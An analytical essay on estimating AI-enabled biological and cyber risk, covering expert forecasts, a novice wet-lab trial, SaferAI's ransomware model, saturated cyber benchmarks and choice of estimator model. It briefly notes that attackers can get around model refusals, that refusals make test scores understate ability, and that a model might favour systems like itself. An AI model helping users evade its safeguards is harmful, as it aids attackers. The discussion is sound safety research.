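The survey also covered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate for this scenario as 1.25 percent, slightly below the 1.5 percent for a good result on a written test. The two medians are so close that their order could easily have been reversed. Still, the experts seem to have treated a good test score as about as dangerous as widespread laboratory ability, although the latter sounds far more alarming.

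The other detail concerns what happened to the estimate once the capability had arrived. A consistent forecaster's overall risk is an average over both possibilities:

P(epidemic) = P(capability) × P(epidemic | capability) + P(no capability) × P(epidemic | no capability)

If the overall risk is 0.3 percent and the risk with the capability is 1.5 percent, the chance of the capability can be at most 20 percent, because the risk without it can't be negative. This fits people who expected a long wait for the capability. When they learned that it already existed, they should have raised their estimate of the risk to about 1.5 percent.

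The institute asked a similar question later in 2025, months after o3 had passed the threshold. The median answer of 77 forecasters was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is loose, because the two groups differed and the second question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, but there is no sign of the fivefold increase. Perhaps people picture a much more powerful AI when a test result seems years away than when a product they can already use has achieved it. If so, estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task may also be too high, whether they come from people or from models trained on human writing.

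Assumptions about safeguards affected the experts' estimates almost as much as the capability did. In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. A model of biological risk that ignored safeguards, as the ransomware model does, would leave out most of what the experts thought could be done to reduce the risk.

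These forecasts would also be a poor standard for judging a panel of language models. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200. No one alive today will be able to observe which end of that range is right, and a model's estimate could fall almost anywhere in it and still count as agreeing with the experts.

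### A trial with a result

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial to answer a narrower question, whether people with almost no laboratory experience can do more of the work of making a virus if they have language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group had the internet but no language models, and the other had the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions or human help. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

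Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These are the medians that *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports, with the ratio between the two columns added:

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
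| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

A language model that copied the virologists' forecasts would have been wrong by 35 percentage points. About 23 of those points came from overestimating how well novices would do with only the internet, and the rest from overestimating how much AI would add.

This matters because a risk study gives its estimators the baseline. If each group had known that 6.6 percent of novices succeed without language models, and had multiplied that figure by the ratio of its own median forecasts with and without them, the virologists would have predicted about 9 percent with language models, the superforecasters 13 percent and the whole sample 15 percent. Using odds ratios instead, to allow for the virologists' high starting point, gives 10, 13 and 16 percent. Either way, the virologists,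 whose actual forecasts were the worst, would have come closest to the observed result. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed, but the virologists' forecasts now look like much weaker evidence that experts overestimate how much AI helps.

The trial's 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three forecasts, so the trial can't settle which was right. It is strong evidence against the predicted success rates, though. If 16 percent of novices with language models could do all three tasks, four or fewer of 77 would succeed in fewer than one trial in 200. Novices with AI did worse than any of these groups expected, but AI may still have helped them as much as the forecasters predicted.

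### Nine successes

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without language models and 40 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the language-model group would have moved the ratio from 0.8 to 1.2.

The separate tasks give a more favorable picture of the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists these success rates:

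| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |

None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

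The table also shows that multiplying the success rates for separate steps can misestimate the chance of completing them all. Multiplying the three rates gives 1.2 percent for the internet-only group and 2.0 percent for the other group, but the true figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The products are too low because the same capable people tended to succeed at everything, and because novices had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. They also wrongly rank the internet-only group below the other. A panel of language models would make the same mistake if its estimates didn't account for each step's chance applying only to people who completed the earlier ones, and its individual answers would all look sensible.

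### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The forecasters could also have been wrong about why novices fail. One popular explanation of the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up only by doing the work. If that were the main obstacle, better language models wouldn't help much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The first step of that task is choosing materials, which requires only a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made the lab work appear to be the bottleneck.

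But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 percent). Much of the failure came earlier, in the choice of materials and method, and the models' bad advice contributed to it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

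This makes it harder to extrapolate from the trial. An estimator could have predicted the 5 percent correctly by assuming that laboratory skill is the obstacle, and then been wrong about every later model, so its written reasons would matter more here than its number.

Language models help novices a lot with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The models gave no clear advantage on one benchmark where everyone received the key scientific paper, so they may have helped on the others mainly by finding information.

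The Active Site trial gave novices a fully equipped laboratory and separate tasks, some of them simplified, which made success easier than it would be for someone working alone. But the novices had only eight weeks, and 40 percent of those with language models never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. The trial also provides little evidence about teams of trained biologists, who need less help and can tell good advice from bad.

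### The forecasts machines could still make

No one seems to have published a language model's forecast of the Active Site trial, though testing this would take little work. The training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ends before the trial began in June 2025, so without web access both models could still forecast it without knowing the results. The human survey had 12 questions with known answers, so the models could be scored on more than two percentages and compared with the 77 people who took it.

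Each model should answer twice, once with the 6.6 percent baseline and once without it. This would separate errors about novices from errors about AI, which the human survey can't do cleanly. The main weakness is that whoever writes the prompts already knows the result. Reusing the ransomware study's prompts with as few changes as possible would leave less room to adjust them.

Forecasting the next trial would be better still. After seeing the 2025 results, the human forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. Those figures may be too low if bad advice was a major reason novices failed. Active Site plans to repeat the trial, but results from a newer trial of similar size don't seem to be available yet. METR would like two trials a year. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier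 models came out while it was running. A panel of language models could register a forecast for each new trial in an afternoon, and after a few trials it would have a track record.

Even a good record would cover only part of a biological risk estimate. When 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They put the risk at 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeed with language models and 5 percent without. They evidently think a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. The step from what novices can do to how many people die still rests entirely on judgment, and a laboratory trial can't check it.

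## What can the estimates be used for?

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures in their ransomware study until someone has validated them. They think the figures can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. This is plausible because an error that affects every estimate equally leaves their order unchanged. But a ranking is of little use if it depends on which language model produced it. The ransomware scenario allows a partial test of whether it does.

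The table shows each panel's estimates of three risk factors, as multiples of the baseline, when attackers have an AI at the highest capability level. The figures for groups and attempts come from second-round medians, and those for the ransom come from first-round medians. The two models answered the reworded ransom question.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group | Ransom when the victim pays |
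|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Opus gives the highest figures throughout, yet all three panels put the factors in the same order.

Once the chance of a complete attack is included, the order depends on the model. The most likely values from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the base model behind the published results, multiply this chance by 2.1 and the number of groups by 1.8, which implies that AI does slightly more to make attacks succeed than to bring in new attackers. Opus's answers imply the opposite, because even certain success at every estimated step would raise the chance only ninefold, about half the increase Opus estimated for the number of groups. Someone who trusted Sonnet might therefore spend money on protecting company networks, while someone who trusted Opus might try to keep new groups out of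 ransomware.

Rankings of the attack steps look no steadier. In Sonnet's answers for the best AI of October 2025, running malicious code accounts for about 42 percent of the rise in the chance of a complete attack (on a logarithmic scale), and gaining administrator rights for 17 percent. But SaferAI reported on the forum LessWrong that gaining administrator rights drove most of the rise in the human panel's results. The comparison is rough because the human ranking uses means and Sonnet's shares use most likely values, but a defender deciding which step to protect first would have received different answers from the two sources.

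Across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues find the most uplift for gaining access, running malicious code and the final step that does the damage. This ranking partly reflects how they modeled the scenarios, because the steps they held constant could not show any uplift and they counted a step as zero in scenarios that leave it out.

Nobody knows whether the scenarios would rank the same with a different base model, because Sonnet alone supplied the AI estimates for eight of the nine. The lowest rankings are especially doubtful, since narrow ranges helped push two scenarios below their baselines. Repeating all nine with another model seems worth the money, because it would test whether the one use that Murray and colleagues recommend is safe. It would cost about $100 with GPT-5.1 or $680 with Opus 4.1, if each scenario cost as much as the ransomware rerun.

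The estimates also can't yet be used to calculate how much a safeguard lowers the risk, which was the question that motivated the study. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. Suppose an AI would raise the yearly loss from $102 million to $300 million, but safeguards limited access to 30 percent of the groups. The loss would then be about $161 million (0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 102). The 30 percent would be another judgment, and a panel of language models would have no benchmark score to base it on.

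### What two benchmarks leave out

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or because a language model graded the answers. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench, neither of which tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money).

This is a problem for the invoice-fraud scenario, where the large estimated increase comes from personalized emails and research on the victims. An AI's skill at cryptography puzzles is weak evidence of its ability to do either. Sonnet presumably based its estimates on information about chatbots and fraud from its training data, and they may well be right. But if the estimates came from that information, the benchmark score contributed almost nothing to them, and there is little reason to trust the curve that connects higher scores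 to higher losses.

A relevant benchmark may still have several scores to choose from. *BountyBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's Codex, running on o3, detected 12.5 percent of the flaws, exploited 47.5 percent and patched 90 percent, with up to three attempts at each task. The ransomware model uses the detection score, but the criminals in its scenario enter through a known flaw that the victim has failed to patch, which seems closer to the exploitation tasks. Using the exploitation score would have raised this AI's result from 12.5 to 47.5 percent and given the experts a different set of capability levels to judge.

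One remedy is to base each estimate on several benchmarks, but the number of questions grows quickly with each one added. Two benchmarks with five levels each give 25 combinations, and three give 125. Ten risk factors would need 250 questions with two benchmarks, compared with 50 in the original study. Murray and colleagues suggest asking only about likely combinations, or estimating one underlying ability from all the scores and relating the risk to that ability. They also suggest asking the same question with different benchmarks to see how the answers change. If the estimated uplift stays low from the easiest task to the hardest, the benchmark may be wrong for that factor.

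The human experts' answers may already show such a difference, since their estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors estimated with it, or the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty.

### Scores at the ceiling

Cybench no longer distinguishes between the best systems. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in Anthropic's subset of Cybench on each of ten attempts, according to its *System Card* (2026), released in April. In July, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reported a score of 94.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on a hard variant of the benchmark.

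BountyBench may soon reach its ceiling too. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detected 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws. The system uses a language model to write search programs based on known flaws, then checks each finding by attacking a test copy of the software. The result isn't comparable with Codex's 12.5 percent, because *Antiproof* uses its own scoring rule and a system built for this task. But it suggests that scores on the detection tasks have little room left to rise.

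Once AI systems can solve every task in a benchmark, a risk model built on it stops responding to further progress. Sonnet's most likely values imply a 10.3 percent chance of a complete attack with the AI of October 2025. Moving only the Cybench factors to their highest level raises this to 10.7 percent, and moving the BountyBench factors too raises it to 13.2 percent, where it stays however capable later systems are. At most, this figure can serve as a lower limit, because the estimate is for an AI that can only just solve the hardest task, and real systems may be far more capable.

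Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show that models with near-maximum benchmark scores can still differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that both scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks used in many early comparisons, although the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. The risk model would give the two systems almost the same result if it used only their Cybench scores.

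Refusals and spending caps can also make scores understate an AI's ability. In the tests that *Beyond Success Rate* describes, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6 percent and scored 9.4 percent, so it succeeded on every attempt it did not refuse. Entering Fable's zero into the ransomware model would return the baseline, as if the AI gave criminals no help, although the ransomware model is supposed to describe attackers who have got past the refusals. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 percent of the tasks under a spending cap of $0.80 and 86.4 percent under a cap of $2.10, and a criminal group with $1 million could spend much more.

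In harder tests such as *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI systems attack simulated computer networks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7 percent of first attempts in one set of these tasks. SaferAI plans to add tests of this kind to its risk models, along with transcripts of AI systems at work and records of real incidents. But models can reach the top score on tests like these too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a Mythos model completed every attack simulation the UK's AI Security Institute had set.

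Each new benchmark requires new estimates. Answers about Cybench tasks, for example, don't carry over to a simulated network. The human study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, and a benchmark could well become too easy before a human panel finished its work. This is one of the better arguments for using language models as estimators, despite their faults.

### One big question or many small ones?

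Some of these problems would disappear if experts estimated the total damage directly. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the risk models, whom SaferAI's researchers address as Fabien, argues for this. Under this proposal, experts would receive everything known about a new AI system, not just two scores, and estimate the yearly harm from releasing it. They could still explain their reasoning and include calculations.

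The critic's main objection to a chain of steps is that attackers and defenders respond to each other. Suppose an AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. If the higher profits attract twice as many attacks, the loss quadruples. If victims then buy better protection and the chance falls back to where it started, the loss is only double the original. Criminals may also run out of easy targets, governments may step in, and software makers may use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws. Any of these could change the total loss more than a shift of a few percentage points at one step would, and an expert who is asked about the steps one by one may never consider them.

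SaferAI's researchers accept that these effects are real and that their fixed picture of attack and defense is probably the method's biggest drawback. They could add links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, which might introduce as much error as it removed. They defend narrow questions because experts found them easier to reason about and some older research on elicitation also favors them. They add that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it can't help anyone decide which step to defend or which new test to build.

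SaferAI's researchers also say that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic replies that this is a poor reason to prefer such questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree with the formula, and the organizers' choice of formula hides that disagreement. The researchers answer that these experts may be imagining different attacks. They concede that averaging over different interpretations might be useful, and that they have no good argument against it. They would like to ask experts about both the steps and the total, and use the direct estimates of the total to check the chain, but they don't have enough time or enough money to pay the experts.

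The critic has the stronger argument about agreement, because nine people can accept every number in a multiplication that leaves out the most important term. But the same objection applies to direct estimates, since an expert who gives only a total may have left out the same term without anyone noticing.

### Asking both ways about worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked the same people both kinds of question. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The study concerns worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which in 2017 caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to building such a worm is what they call an elite exploit, an attack on widely used software that gives extensive control of a machine without its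 user clicking on anything.

Instead of using benchmark scores, they asked respondents to imagine a study finding that 25 percent of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work with AI. Developing such exploits is much closer to real harm than solving a contest puzzle, but somebody would have to run such a study before the estimates applied to an actual system.

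For the chain, Halstead and Righetti divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to leading states. If pᵢ is the chance that class i is both able and willing to launch a worm within a year, the expected damage from the first major attack is

(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅)) × damage per attack

The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Counting only the first attack avoids guessing whether it would inspire imitators or improve defenses, which is one answer to the critic's point about reactions. With this method, the imagined AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

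The direct questions went to 13 superforecasters and up to eight cybersecurity experts in the summer of 2025. These are the median answers for 2026, with the baseline chances worked out from the reported increases:

| Question | Group | Baseline | With the imagined AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
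| Total damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The ratios are fairly close, but the baselines for total damage are about ten times too high, judging by past worms, which suggest average damage of about $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti reject these baselines as implausible. The probabilities in the upper half of the table fit the historical record much better. The contrast between the ratios and the dollar amounts supports the advice to trust relative changes more than absolute amounts, at least when the same people give both figures.

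Very unlikely disasters may explain part of the excess. Respondents divided their probability among ranges of damage, and the median expert gave a 0.095 percent chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If a typical value for that range is $3 trillion, this chance alone adds nearly $3 billion to the expected damage, more than the historical average for all such worms. Few people can say whether they mean one chance in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but here the choice changes the expected damage by billions of dollars a year. Asking the question directly doesn't remove this problem, and neither does asking a language model.

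The worm study also complicates the claim that agreement is easier on narrow questions. The experts, the superforecasters, and Halstead and Righetti all agreed on the approximate size of the risk but disagreed about its parts, such as how willing states would be to launch a worm and which attackers would cause most of the damage. Some of the agreement comes from the method, because all three groups' chains used the same figures for damage per attack. But without the chains, nobody would have seen that the groups reached similar totals for different reasons.

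Direct questions also made it possible to ask about policy. The median respondents thought the risk would be lower if a company kept a model behind its safeguards instead of releasing it freely, or if selected defenders got a four-month head start, but they disagreed widely about how much. Researchers could not have assessed a head start using a chain with fixed defenses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that took a similar approach. It asked forecasters for the total financial loss from cybercrime and posed many of its questions under several scenarios of AI progress.

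Halstead and Righetti didn't use machine estimators, but a panel of language models could easily estimate the total both directly and by multiplying estimates for each step. SaferAI didn't compare the two methods with people because it lacked the time and money, but those limits hardly apply to language models. If a panel's direct total were ten times the product of its step estimates, an analyst would know that something was missing from the chain of steps or wrong with the total, but not which.

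### Combining people and machines

Having one expert check the machine estimates, as SaferAI did, takes little work. The expert should notice a figure that is wrong by a factor of five, but probably won't notice that an attack step estimated at 66 percent should be 72 percent.

The reviewer may also anchor on the draft. Suppose an expert would have said 75 percent without help, but sees a machine estimate of 65 and settles on 70. Averaging two separate answers would also have given 70, but the analyst would have known that the expert and the machine were ten points apart. After the review, they appear to agree. Analysts can test reviewers by secretly changing a few values before the review and counting how many of the changes the reviewers notice.

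Collecting the human answers first prevents the machine's estimate from anchoring them. Halstead and Righetti removed their own estimates from the 16-page briefing they gave respondents for the same reason. Afterward they concluded that sharing everything would be better next time, because respondents would have more information and the reasons for any disagreement would be clearer. A Delphi study can do both by collecting the first-round answers without the machine's estimate, then including the estimate and its arguments in the feedback before the second round.

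The machine panel should then count as one participant. If five personas were averaged with nine experts, the personas would have 36 percent of the weight while contributing little more information than a single estimator. Counting them as one participant would reduce their weight to 10 percent.

Experts could also concentrate on the factors where their time makes the most difference. For the strongest AI, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differ much more for groups and attempts than for the ransom. A human panel that covered only groups and attempts would answer 10 questions instead of 50, and experts might be easier to recruit for a few days than for a month. The panel should also answer a few randomly chosen questions on which the models' estimates agree, because both models can make the same mistake.

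When the evidence changes, an analyst can use a machine panel to update the human experts' estimates rather than replace them. Suppose the experts estimated 30 groups and the machine panel estimated 20, and the machine estimate rises to 24 after a new report on criminals' use of AI. Applying the same 20 percent rise to the experts' estimate gives 36. This uses the machine panel only for the size of the change, which is probably safer than using it for the level. Both machine estimates must come from the same base model. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the analyst should first put the old question to the new model. Otherwise, a change of model could look like a change in the risk.

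### Whose model should make the estimate?

The ransomware study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the machine estimates and used its score of 55 percent on Cybench to represent the best AI of October 2025 on that benchmark. The model, which Anthropic made, was therefore estimating how much criminals would gain from an AI about as capable as itself.

There is no sign that this affected the results. The prompts described the attackers' AI by the hardest task it could solve, not by name, so Sonnet had no obvious way to recognize itself. Sonnet's estimates of the extra risk were lower than the experts', but Opus 4.1, also made by Anthropic, gave far higher estimates than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Researchers could test for favoritism directly by asking the same question about an unnamed AI, one named Claude and one named GPT, all with identical abilities.

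A more serious concern is that a company can choose its estimator. For the strongest AI, Opus 4.1's answers imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. A developer that wanted to release a product could run several models with several prompts and publish the lowest result without altering any numbers. The organizer of a human panel can also choose whom to invite, but recruiting a second panel takes months, and the experts may tell others about it. A developer can rerun a panel of models in minutes and doesn't have to keep a record.

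An outside evaluator could prevent most of this by committing to the questions, prompts and base models before seeing any answers, and by including at least one model from a competitor. It would also have to publish every run. SaferAI says it has begun working with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organizations build their own risk models. Rules about who chooses the estimator would be easier to agree on now, before a company's release date depends on the estimate.
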